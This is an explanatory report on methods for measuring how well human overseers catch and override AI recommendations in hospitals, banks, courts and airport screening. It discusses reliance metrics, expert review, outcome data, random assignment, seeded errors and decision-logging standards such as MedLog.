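With equal harms, the best threshold β is 9 in A and 49 in B. Under the bell-curve model, A's overseers intervene at about 13, so they are slightly too cautious, while B's intervene at about 5, which makes them far too quick to intervene. Even at the best threshold, B's overseers would catch only about two errors per 1,000 decisions and introduce about one. Telling them to intervene less often would stop the damage, but review would still achieve very little unless they became better at recognising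 errors or had more information.

One pair of weights is often too crude, because the harm depends on what the AI recommended. Dismissing a correct sepsis alert leaves a sick patient untreated, while accepting a false one leads to unnecessary treatment. But when the software misses a case of sepsis, accepting its output is the dangerous mistake. A hospital should therefore keep separate tables for patients with and without an alert, each with its own weights. A bank needs separate tables for recommended refusals and recommended approvals.

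Choosing the weights is a value judgement, and the people affected may disagree about it. A bank loses money on a bad loan, while most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant. If a bank published only a weighted score, readers could not see how it had weighed these two errors against each other. Publishing e, h and f for each kind of recommendation would let an applicants' organisation apply different weights and see whether the bank still did well.

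### What the overseer would have decided alone

An overseer who accepts a wrong output may have abandoned a correct judgement because of the AI, or she may have been wrong anyway. To tell which, researchers need a record of her judgement from before she saw the output. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) notes that, in general, researchers can't separate reliance on AI advice from a result that would have occurred without it unless they measure performance both before and after the advice.

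*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. In 20 of them, participants first decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their minds. This design produces four informative combinations.

| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
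| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which people end up right when their first judgement was right and the AI's advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which they end up right when their first judgement was wrong and the AI's advice was right.

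Suppose that two loan officers each see 100 wrong recommendations and override 40 of them. The first had judged 70 of the applications correctly before seeing the recommendation. He stuck to his view in 38 and gave way in 32, so his RSR is 54%. His other two overrides were on applications he had first misjudged. The second had judged only 40 correctly and kept to all of them, for an RSR of 100%. Their detection rates are identical, but the first officer defers too much. The second needs better training in judging applications or better files, and would probably gain little from a course on automation bias.

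RSR leaves out cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when the person's first judgement already agrees with the AI's advice. But a patient is still at risk when both the clinician and the software overlook sepsis, and h counts that case as a missed error. An institution that reported only RSR could look excellent even if its staff shared all of its software's blind spots, so the two measures have to be read together.

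A stricter comparison uses the best achievable result. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's actual decisions with an ideal combination of their own predictions and the AI's, and with either source alone. In a hospital, this would show whether clinicians had useful information that they failed to apply. The comparison also requires clinicians to make their own predictions before they see the AI's.

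Simpler measures are common but less informative. The agreement fraction is how often people agree with the AI, and the switch fraction is how often they change their first answer after seeing its advice. For estimates on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people shift towards the AI's answer. If a clinician puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, the software puts it at 60% and she settles on 30%, she has moved a quarter of the way. None of these measures depends on whether the AI was right, so a high score can reflect good judgement or blind trust.

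Outside the laboratory, asking for a first judgement adds work to every case, and committing to an answer may change how people treat the advice that follows. It may also be impossible, as when a clinician looks at a patient only because an alert went off and so has no earlier opinion to record. Institutions could instead collect first judgements for a small random sample of cases. It is also uncertain how far the existing experiments apply to institutions, since Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices and seven used simulated AI.

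### Review time

Review time is easy to measure because most computer systems can record how long an overseer spends on a case. It is most useful for finding cases that the overseer can't have reviewed. If a loan file takes two minutes to read and officers confirm refusals after four seconds, they didn't read the files.

Above that minimum, extra time is weak evidence of better oversight. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds on average, while people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds. The two groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

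*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own. Twelve employees of a technology company judged whether the answers from completed agent runs were correct. Participants spent about as long on average when they recognised a wrong answer as when they missed one: 271 and 252 seconds with a standard display, and 230 and 234 seconds with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Confidence was misleading, since participants who missed errors were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the standard one (3.6). Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard display and 77% with the new one, too small a difference to mean much with twelve people.

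Peh and colleagues record time in their test but leave it out of the score, because a candidate who sends the AI's answer unread will always be the fastest. Rewarding slower reviews would not help either, since an overseer can leave a file open without reading it. A sensible report would give the share of reviews that took less than a plausible minimum time, alongside the detection and false override rates.

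### Free text

A yes-or-no recommendation is either right or wrong, but an AI-drafted discharge summary can be mostly right and contain one dangerous mistake. If each summary is counted as a single output and almost every one needs some correction, e will be close to 100%. A clinician who fixes a typing error but misses a wrong drug dose will also be counted as having caught the wrong output.

In their test, Peh and colleagues treat each statement as a separate item to check. If a summary contains 40 statements, three of them wrong, and a clinician corrects two of the three but wrongly changes one of the 37 correct ones, then h is 67% and f is 2.7%. They also place true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that anyone who changes every statement that looks odd does badly.

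Counting statements misses omissions. Leaving out an allergy is a serious error, but there is no statement to mark as wrong, so reviewers need a separate list of what the summary should have contained. A clinician may also replace one wrong statement with another, for example by noticing that a dose of 50 mg is wrong and changing it to 5 mg when the patient needs 10 mg. The formula for the final error rate does not hold in such cases, because it assumes that overriding a wrong output always corrects it. A hospital would have to record both whether the clinician noticed the error and whether the new text was correct.

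Statements also differ greatly in importance. Peh and colleagues account for this by rating a candidate below the basic standard for a task after any critical failure, no matter how good the rest of the work is. A hospital could likewise report missed dangerous errors separately, so that correcting twenty spelling mistakes can't make up for missing one wrong dose.

### Chains of actions

Detection is even harder to measure when an agent takes a chain of actions. An agent handling a refund might look up the order, calculate the refund, pay it and email the customer. If it misreads the order, every later step may be wrong, and counting each wrong step would turn one mistake into four. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) instead has reviewers look for the "first consequential error", meaning the earliest step, missed step or unfounded assumption that made success substantially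 less likely. The detection rate would then be the share of failing runs in which the overseer stepped in at or soon after that error.

The timing of oversight matters because an overseer who notices a wrong refund after the agent has paid it is too late to prevent it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checking an agent's work only at the end with checking at chosen points along the way. The 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster on average with the intermediate checks, which mainly reflects having less work to redo. A benchmark would also need to record the share of errors people caught, which completion time doesn't measure.

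Even a well-timed intervention may not help, since the agent might have recovered without it or might fail anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures the effect of interventions directly in a simulated online shop. It restores the simulation to the moment before the intervention, then lets the agent continue five times with the supervisor's replacement action and five times with the original action. If the agent succeeds in four of the five runs with the replacement and one of the five without it, the intervention earns 60 points, minus 5 for the interruption. The benchmark also includes runs that would have succeeded without intervention, so needless interventions lose points.

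The supervisors in that study were AI models, but a person could take the same test. A model that was among the best at diagnosing failed runs afterwards was the weakest of the five at preventing failures live, so how well overseers explain past failures may be a poor measure of how well they prevent new ones. It is not known whether this is true of people. The method also requires an environment that can be rerun, such as a simulated shop, so it can't be used in a hospital ward.

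With agents, there may be no reviewed decision to count. New users of a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's report on the company's research. An override rate per step means little when most steps go unreviewed. An institution could instead report how much human review a system needs to reach a set level of reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

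## Finding out whether an override was right

An institution can calculate detection and false override rates only once it has established which AI outputs were wrong. An output can be wrong on the evidence available at the time, or turn out to be wrong later. A clinician who dismisses a sepsis alert for a patient with normal blood pressure, temperature and test results has decided reasonably, even if the patient develops sepsis the next day. Expert reviewers usually judge decisions on what was known at the time, while outcome records show what happened afterwards, so the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same override. An institution therefore has to define "wrong" before it chooses a method.

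### Expert review of past cases

The most direct method is to show experts what the overseer could see in a sample of past cases and ask whether the AI output was right. Experts can judge accepted outputs as well as overridden ones, but they disagree with each other, sometimes badly.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 300 clinical cases to AI systems stage by stage and asked people with clinical backgrounds to judge the systems' decisions. In a pilot study, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions, each of which an AI judge had flagged as a system's first error in a case. Agreement was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28 on whether the AI system had made an error at all, 0.16 on whether the patient could have suffered at least moderate harm, and 0.04 on whether the decision was clinically unacceptable.

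Fleiss' kappa measures how far the agreement among several raters exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of raters who give the same answer, averaged over all cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If raters call half of all decisions errors, two of them answering at random would agree 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.28 means that the real raters agreed 64% of the time. If they call 90% of decisions errors, chance agreement is 82%, and the same kappa means that they agreed 87% of the time. The AI judge had picked out decisions that looked wrong, which may have made one answer much more common and lowered kappa, but a kappa of 0.04 is still very close to chance.

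Mistakes by expert reviewers can badly distort a detection rate. In the earlier example, institution B's overseers caught 10 of 20 wrong outputs and wrongly overrode 40 of 980 correct ones. Suppose expert reviewers recognise all 20 errors but also label 5% of the correct outputs, or 49, as wrong. The overseers will have overridden about two of those 49. The measured detection rate is therefore 12 out of 69, or 17%, when the true rate is 50%. The distortion is worst where the software is most accurate, because the correct outputs mislabelled as wrong then outnumber the real errors.

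For their main results, Chen and colleagues had three annotators score each decision independently and used the median. If the scores were far apart, or an annotator disputed a critical action such as a discharge, one of three senior physicians decided instead. This happened for 23% of decisions. The senior physicians also checked a random tenth of the rest and changed whether a decision counted as unacceptable or potentially unsafe in only 2% of the cases they checked. This procedure gives every case a usable answer, but one senior physician's ruling doesn't show that another would have agreed.

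Checking decisions this way is also expensive. The 1,372 decisions in the main audit required 4,116 ratings before any senior physician became involved. An AI judge would have been cheaper, but it rated 50% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physicians' reference standard. Chen and colleagues instead used the AI judge to choose which cases people should review. They sampled the flagged cases more heavily, then weighted each sampled case by the number of cases it represented. A hospital could similarly review every override and one in twenty accepted outputs, counting each sampled accepted output twenty times. One missed error in that sample would then count as twenty, so a few cases could change the result a lot.

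Hindsight is another source of bias. A reviewer who knows that a patient had sepsis will find it easier to see the early signs and harder to excuse a clinician who dismissed the alert. Chen and colleagues told their annotators the final diagnosis because this helps reveal risks that the AI system missed. To limit the bias, they released each case's evidence in time order and hid everything that came later. They also instructed the AI judge not to penalise a missed diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support. A hospital that wants a stricter test could also hide the diagnosis.

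### Following outcomes

Collecting outcome records takes little extra work because institutions already keep them. A bank knows which borrowers repaid, and a hospital knows which patients became seriously ill. But the decision under review affects which outcomes anyone can see. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose software recommends refusing 300 loan applicants, and a loan officer overrides 60 of the recommendations. Two years later, 51 of the 60 borrowers have kept up their payments and 9 have defaulted. If a wrong refusal means refusing someone who would have repaid, the officer caught 51 wrong refusals. To calculate his detection rate, the bank also needs to know how many he missed, but it can't observe whether the other 240 applicants would have repaid because they never received loans.

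| Share of the 240 who would have repaid | Wrong refusals missed | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 120 | 30% |
| 85%, as among the approved applicants | 204 | 20% |
| All | 240 | 18% |

The officer presumably approved the applicants who looked safest, so 85% is probably too high an estimate of how many refused applicants would have repaid. The bank can't check this from its own records.

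When the software recommends approving a loan and the officer refuses it, the bank never learns whether he prevented a default. It sees whether borrowers repay only when he accepts the recommendation.

Repayment is also a questionable test of whether a refusal was wrong. A bank that loses money when 15% of borrowers default may have good reason to refuse a whole group of applicants of whom 85% would repay. Most of those refusals would be wrong if judged by outcomes, even though all of them were right given the bank's lending policy and the evidence it had.

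A hospital sees the outcomes of all its patients, but treatment changes those outcomes. If a clinician gives antibiotics because of an alert and the patient never develops sepsis, either the alert was false or the treatment worked, and the record may look the same in both cases. For example, if 40 of 100 alerts are correct and prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of those 40 patients, only ten patients develop sepsis. A hospital that counted the other 90 alerts as false would overstate the share of false alerts, which is actually 60%. It would also count 30 correct decisions to accept an alert as mistakes.

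A hospital can learn a good deal from patient outcomes about whether its clinicians were right to dismiss sepsis alerts, because an untreated patient who stays well probably didn't have sepsis. Outcomes are much less informative about the alerts clinicians acted on.

### Cases that reach reviewers almost at random

Researchers can recover some of the missing information about outcomes when cases are assigned to reviewers at random. The best-developed work concerns bail decisions, since judges in many US courts receive an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Selective labels are a problem here too, because researchers can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new crime if released.

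Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges worked in rotating shifts, so chance largely determined whether a defendant came before a lenient or a strict judge. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

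A judge can override an algorithm because she disagrees about who is risky, or because she prefers to release more people in general. To isolate the first reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again) there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

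Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so their behaviour had to be estimated. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct in 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. Cases were assigned at random, so the judges started with similar defendants. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 18% for the whole group, including those who were detained.

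The judges' overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random, and about 90% did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. In a survey, these more skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, which the algorithm did not use, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the evidence about what distinguishes the best judges as only suggestive, because there were so few of them.

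The near-random assignment was essential. Angelova and colleagues also tried assuming that none of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, and then that all of them would have. Under those two assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

The method needs a clear goal and many reviewers, some of whom release nearly everyone in the relevant group. Bail judges in this city had a clear goal because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, but a clinician has to weigh several harms at once. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well individual judges performed. A bank could use the method to learn whether its loan officers' overrides help on average, but not to rank the officers.

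An institution can also create the randomness itself by randomly showing reviewers the AI output in some cases and hiding it in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops the statistics for this design and applies them to 1,891 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The algorithm recommended either cash bail or release without it. A decision counted as an error if it released someone without cash bail who then offended or missed court, or required cash bail from someone who would have done neither without it.

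The court can't observe the second type of error, yet the design still shows whether the recommendations change the total. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group, and that in each group an unknown number, G, of people would cause no trouble if released without cash bail. Then:

errors = people released who cause trouble + (G − people released who cause no trouble)

Suppose G defendants in each group would cause no trouble if released. If judges without the recommendation release 700 people, of whom 100 cause trouble, they make 100 + (G − 600) errors. If judges with the recommendation release 720, of whom 98 cause trouble, they make 98 + (G − 622). G should be about the same in both groups because they were formed at random, so it cancels out and the second total is 24 lower. The defendants must not know whether the judge saw the recommendation, since knowing might affect their behaviour.

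In the interim data from Dane County, the algorithm's recommendations did not significantly change the error rate. Among cases where the algorithm recommended cash bail, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation helped judges override it correctly. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judges, mainly because it would have required cash bail from too many people who didn't need it.

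This finding appears to contradict that of Angelova and colleagues, who made a different comparison. The Dane County algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. The algorithm may have done worse than the judges partly because its threshold was too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by holding the release rate fixed. Benchmark designers would also have to decide whether to hold such rates fixed. If banks differ in how much risk they want to take, comparing their total errors will partly measure their lending policies.

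### Seeded errors

Seeded errors, which the EDPS checklist calls injected anomalies, are wrong outputs that an institution creates and places among real ones, so it already knows the right answer. Airports have used a similar technique for more than 25 years. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing software that randomly inserted images of guns and other threats into X-rays of real bags and recorded how screeners responded. In the United Kingdom, the technique is a regulated part of cabin baggage screening, according to the contractor QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*.

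In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the system immediately revealed whether the software had added it. If so, the screener examined the bag again without the false threat.

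A reliability of 0.7 required about 100 tests per person. At that level, 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them and the rest was chance. That is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. On average, reaching 0.8 required 214 tests per person in half a year, and reaching 0.9 required 481.

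Numbers like these would be hard to reach for a single loan officer at a bank. If 2% of applications contained a seeded error, the officer would have to review 5,000 applications to see 100 seeded errors, which would take 250 working days at 20 applications a day. The bank could get a useful figure for all its officers combined much sooner. If together they saw 100 seeded errors and caught half, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way.

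Screeners who caught more false threats were also better at catching real ones. The airport also sent people through security with hidden weapons and other prohibited items, and screeners whose scores on the false images were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% better odds of finding them. But screeners caught a larger share of the false images than of the real objects, so a reviewer who catches 90% of seeded errors may catch a smaller share of real ones. Some of the images look artificial, and Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that this could undermine the technique. Tests can also become too easy. As average scores rose past 90%, the differences between screeners shrank, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

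Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, and adding fake threats makes targets less rare. That is good for security, but an institution that seeds many errors may find its overseers more alert than they would be without seeding.

The choice of planted errors also matters. A bank that plants only data errors, such as a repaid debt counted twice, won't find out whether officers would notice a score that undervalues self-employed applicants. It also needs cases where the output is known to be right, or it can't calculate a false override rate. Buser and colleagues couldn't, because many of the bags that screeners rejected did break a rule, such as the one on liquids.

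Breast screening shows how both rates can be measured. UK staff who read mammograms must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that issues sets of 60 test cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers*). The cases come from real patients. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) analysed ten sets and 1,258 readers. Pathology results showed which breasts contained cancer, and a normal follow-up after three years showed which did not. The average reader recalled 87.5% of the breasts with cancer for further tests and cleared 79.2% of those without.

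Readers know they are taking a test, and 27% of the breasts in it contained cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Even so, test scores are somewhat related to performance in real screening. Chen, James and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship between Mammography Readers' Real-Life Performance and Performance in a Test*, compared 452 readers' PERFORMS scores with three years of their screening results. Among women recalled by readers with outlying test scores, the share who had cancer was nearly a fifth lower than for other readers.

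Since everyone reads the same cases, differences in caseload can't explain differences in scores. The approach also works internationally. Michalopoulou, Gilbert and Chen used a single set of 40 cases to compare readers from several countries.

PERFORMS tests how well people read mammograms, and it could also test how well they oversee AI. Taib and colleagues ran a commercial AI system on the same ten sets. At its recommended threshold, it missed 36 of the 318 breasts with cancer and flagged 111 of the 882 without. The right answer is known for all 147 errors. If readers saw the AI's output beside each image, the organisers could measure how many of its errors readers caught and how many of its correct outputs they overrode, without inventing any mistakes.

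### A second decision made without the AI output

An institution can also give the same case to a second person who doesn't see the AI output. A second reviewer who sees the output may be influenced by it and repeat the first reviewer's mistake. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

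In Dane County, judges disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was hidden and in 24.5% when they could see it. Seeing the recommendation reduced disagreement by less than a fifth, so most of the overrides were probably decisions the judges would have made anyway.

But a disagreement between the AI and the second reviewer doesn't show which of them is right. Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and the second reviewer is wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the AI. They will disagree 140 times. The AI will be wrong in 45 of those cases and the reviewer in the other 95. They will also agree on the wrong answer five times, and no one will notice. In practice, people and software often find the same cases difficult, so they would probably share more errors than this. An expert still has to settle the disagreements, although reviewing 140 cases is much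 less work than reviewing 1,000.

The main drawback is the time it takes the second person. Having two people read every mammogram increases cancer detection by 6–15% but is difficult when staff are scarce, according to ecancer's *AI performs comparably to human readers of mammograms*. An institution that only wants to measure oversight can have the second person review a small random sample of cases. The law sometimes requires a second person. Article 14 of the AI Act, which Langer and colleagues reprint, bars institutions from acting on a match from certain biometric identification systems until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing and migration. The article doesn't require institutions to hide the match from these two people, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than two blind decisions.

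### What a hospital and a bank could each run

| Method | Hospital with sepsis alerts | Bank with credit recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Suitable for accepted and dismissed alerts, and for patients who had no alert | Suitable for data errors and breaches of lending policy, but experts can't know who would have repaid |
| Outcomes | Most useful for patients whom nobody treated | Available only for approved loans, often after years |
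| Near-random assignment | Possible if many clinicians share similar patients | Possible if a central queue distributes applications among many officers |
| Seeded errors | Past or simulated cases, away from live care | Fictional applications in the normal queue |
| Blind second decision | Possible for a sample, if the second clinician works from the record as it stood | Straightforward, because the file can go to another officer without the score |

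A hospital could start with expert review and a set of past cases with known answers. Sepsis develops quickly, so a second clinician who examined the patient an hour later might be assessing a different condition. A bank could start with blind second decisions and seeded errors, since its files don't change while they wait and it has no outcomes for the applicants who matter most to the test.

Airports can insert false threats into live work because the threat is only an image. The system reveals it at once, and the screener checks the real bag before it moves on. A bank could do the same by holding each decision until the officer has responded, then revealing the seeded error and showing the true recommendation. If the system failed to reveal the error, a real applicant could lose a loan. Using fictional applicants avoids that risk, provided the bank removes them from its accounts and its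 reports to regulators.

A false sepsis alert about a real patient is much harder to justify. Within minutes, it could lead to unnecessary antibiotics or draw a clinician away from someone who is seriously ill. Repeated false alerts could also teach staff to ignore real ones. Withholding a correct alert to see whether a clinician notices the sepsis unaided would be worse. In less urgent work, such as reading mammograms, a hospital could mix old cases into the daily list without affecting anyone's treatment.

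Experiments without false outputs can cause harm too. Randomly hiding an AI output is defensible when nobody knows whether it helps, as in Dane County, but not once there is good evidence that it saves lives. A bank could solve its selective labels problem by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Some would default on debts they would otherwise never have had, so the bank would need to keep the loans small and limit what it did to recover the money.

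The airport's screeners knew that the system was monitoring them, and a hospital or bank should likewise tell its staff that it tests them. It should also be careful about punishing individuals for low scores. In the last half-year that Buser and colleagues studied, none of the screeners had seen enough false images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.9, and a loan officer who has seen only 30 seeded errors could easily get a bad score by chance.

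## What a common record of reviewed decisions must contain

Every way of checking overrides starts from a record of what the software recommended and what the overseer then did. Institutions keep these records for their own purposes and often count different things, so the same work can produce very different override figures. A sepsis model might recalculate a patient's risk every five minutes for two days and raise six alerts, all of which the clinician dismisses. A hospital that counts alerts would log six overrides out of six, a rate of 100%. A hospital that counts risk scores would log six out of 576, or about 1%. A hospital that counts patients would log one override.

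Two institutions can compare their figures only if their records use the same definitions of a single decision and of an override. The records also need a field for whether the output was later found to be right or wrong. No existing standard appears to cover all of this, but several, mostly in medicine, cover part of it.

### A log entry for every model output

The most detailed proposal is MedLog. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) presents it as medicine's counterpart to syslog, a protocol that lets many kinds of computer record events in one format. MedLog creates a nine-field record each time a model runs, whether or not a person looks at the result.

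| MedLog field | Contents | Use in measuring oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, event identifier and MedLog version | Links later information to the right output |
| Model | Model and version, with references to its documentation | Separates changes in the software from changes in the overseers |
| User | The process that ran the model and, where possible, the person behind it | May identify the overseer |
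| Target | The patient or insurance claim that the output concerns | Groups repeated outputs about one patient |
| Inputs | The data the model received, or a pointer to them | Lets reviewers judge the output on the evidence available |
| Artifacts | Optional internal details, such as confidence estimates | Helps explain errors |
| Outputs | The scores, alerts or text intended for people | Shows what the overseer had to judge |
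| Outcomes | Clinicians' actions and patients' results, when feasible | May reveal an override, and helps establish whether it was right |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments | May reveal an override and the reason for it |

The first message creates a record when the model starts, and later messages with the same identifier add the output, the clinician's response and the patient's outcome. A hospital can therefore add an outcome weeks later.

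MedLog's main weakness for measuring oversight is that it has no field reserved for the overseer's decision. One hospital could store a dismissed alert under outcomes, another could store it under feedback, and a third could leave it out. For hospitals with few resources, Noori and colleagues suggest a minimal version with only the header, model and outputs, which would be too little to calculate an override rate. The user field may not identify the overseer, because a scheduled job often runs the model. Even when a person is involved, attributing a response to one clinician is harder on a ward, where a team shares the patient's care, than in an outpatient clinic.

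### What four pilots recorded

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog at four sites.

| Site | What the model does | Patients | Records | What produced a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 212 | 223,840 | Each five-minute prediction |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Warns of worsening tetanus, using a wearable sensor | 15 | 3,406 | Each alert, at a predicted probability above 50% |
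| San Diego | Extracts answers from patient notes for a report on sepsis care | 60 | 3,766 | Each call to a language model |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 791,319 | 2,914,264 | Each prediction |

A record means something different at each site. In San Diego, the system asked the language model some questions several times and took the majority answer, which produced a median of 63 records per patient. If a person reviewed only the finished report, those 63 records would count as one reviewed decision.

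The choice of what to log also determines which errors anyone can find later. In Ho Chi Minh City, if a patient got worse without triggering an alert, there would have been no record of the miss. Bern logged every prediction, which exposed a fault that clinicians could not see at the bedside. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last laboratory test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order tests when they are worried, so it predicted lower risk for patients without recent tests. A log of alarms alone would not have revealed this problem, because low scores raise no alarm.

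A change in the software can also alter an override rate. In Bern, 16.5% of alarms came within an hour of admission, when doctors are already paying close attention and the model has little data. The cluster of early alarms looked much the same whether or not patients later developed organ failure. The hospital then stopped sending doctors the alarms from that first hour. If doctors had been dismissing 90% of those alarms and 50% of the rest (invented figures), the override rate would have fallen from 57% to 50% without any change in how they responded. An outsider could not interpret the drop without knowing when the hospital changed its alarm policy.

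Noori and colleagues used test orders to study how doctors in Bern reacted to alarms. The chance of a new lactate test within four hours was 74% after a circulatory alarm and 60% after randomly chosen comparison times. They acknowledge that doctors may have noticed the patient getting worse without the alarm. A later action is therefore weak evidence that an overseer accepted an output.

The Vietnamese pilot collected explicit responses, and 1,105 of its records include a clinician's comments on the patient's state and the model's performance. For one patient, the clinician confirmed eight alerts as signs of the most severe form of tetanus. The clinician dismissed or was unsure about another five that came less than six hours before the patient developed that form. If all 13 alerts were right, the false override rate was at most 5 in 13, or 38%. The published figures do not include how many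 false alerts the clinician dismissed, so the detection rate is unknown. The clinician was not treating the patient, and the answers did not affect care.

The San Diego and New York analyses examine the models, not the people who used them. The New York results still matter for the design of a record because the model's accuracy varied with the time of day. Patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, but the model predicted 31.7% on average. Staff who rely on such a model in the evening face more errors than daytime staff, so the record must include the time of each output to allow a fair comparison.

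### Adding a judgement of each output

MedLog covers only health care. In *Toward AI epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) proposes a record with eight fields for use across medicine, finance, law and public administration. The journal *AI & Society* accepted this concept paper in July 2026. Its title refers to how epidemiologists linked smoking to lung cancer before anyone understood the mechanism. Tempest-Walters hopes that institutions could similarly find patterns of AI failure in standard records of outputs and experts' responses, without understanding the models' internal workings.

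The paper illustrates the fields with a hypothetical mortgage application.

| Field | Entry in the mortgage case |
|---|---|
| Mission | Whether to approve the application |
| Conclusion | Reject |
| Justification | A short employment history strongly predicts default |
| Risk level | Medium, because the lender could still put right the harm from a wrong decision |
| Policy alignment | High, because the rejection follows lending policy |
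| Evidential alignment | Low, because research finds employment history a weak predictor once income stability is taken into account |
| Override | Yes |
| Corrective option | Conditional approval |

The expert looks again because the score for evidence is low. She contests the rejection and tells the AI system how the applicant has recovered since a past bankruptcy. The system changes its recommendation to conditional approval, and she exports that as the final version.

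Keeping both recommendations is useful here because the expert and the AI system end up agreeing, so a log of only the final output would show no override. But the record doesn't show that the first recommendation was wrong. The expert changed it by supplying new information, and the rejection might have been reasonable without that information. Before counting this as a caught error, a bank would have to decide whether an output can be wrong because of facts the system never received.

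A second language model, acting as judge, extracts the mission, conclusion and justification from the conversation. It then grades the risk and the two kinds of alignment as high, medium or low against the institution's policies and a body of evidence. Tempest-Walters concedes that this is circular, since one opaque model is judging another and the two may share biases. The proposed safeguards include explicit scoring rules, a judge from a different model family and a check against human experts before anyone relies on the scores. Tempest-Walters says these reduce the problem but do not remove it.

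In a small demonstration, the judge scored 57 treatment plans for 19 fictional rheumatology patients twice. It gave the same policy score 84% of the time and the same evidence score 81% of the time. This shows that the judge is fairly consistent, but not that its scores are correct. The plans came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists. The specialists' average evidence score was lower than GPT-4's, partly because they gave brief explanations and sometimes relied on evidence that was missing from the judge's reference document. A benchmark that treated low scores as errors would therefore penalise some experts for using evidence the document lacks.

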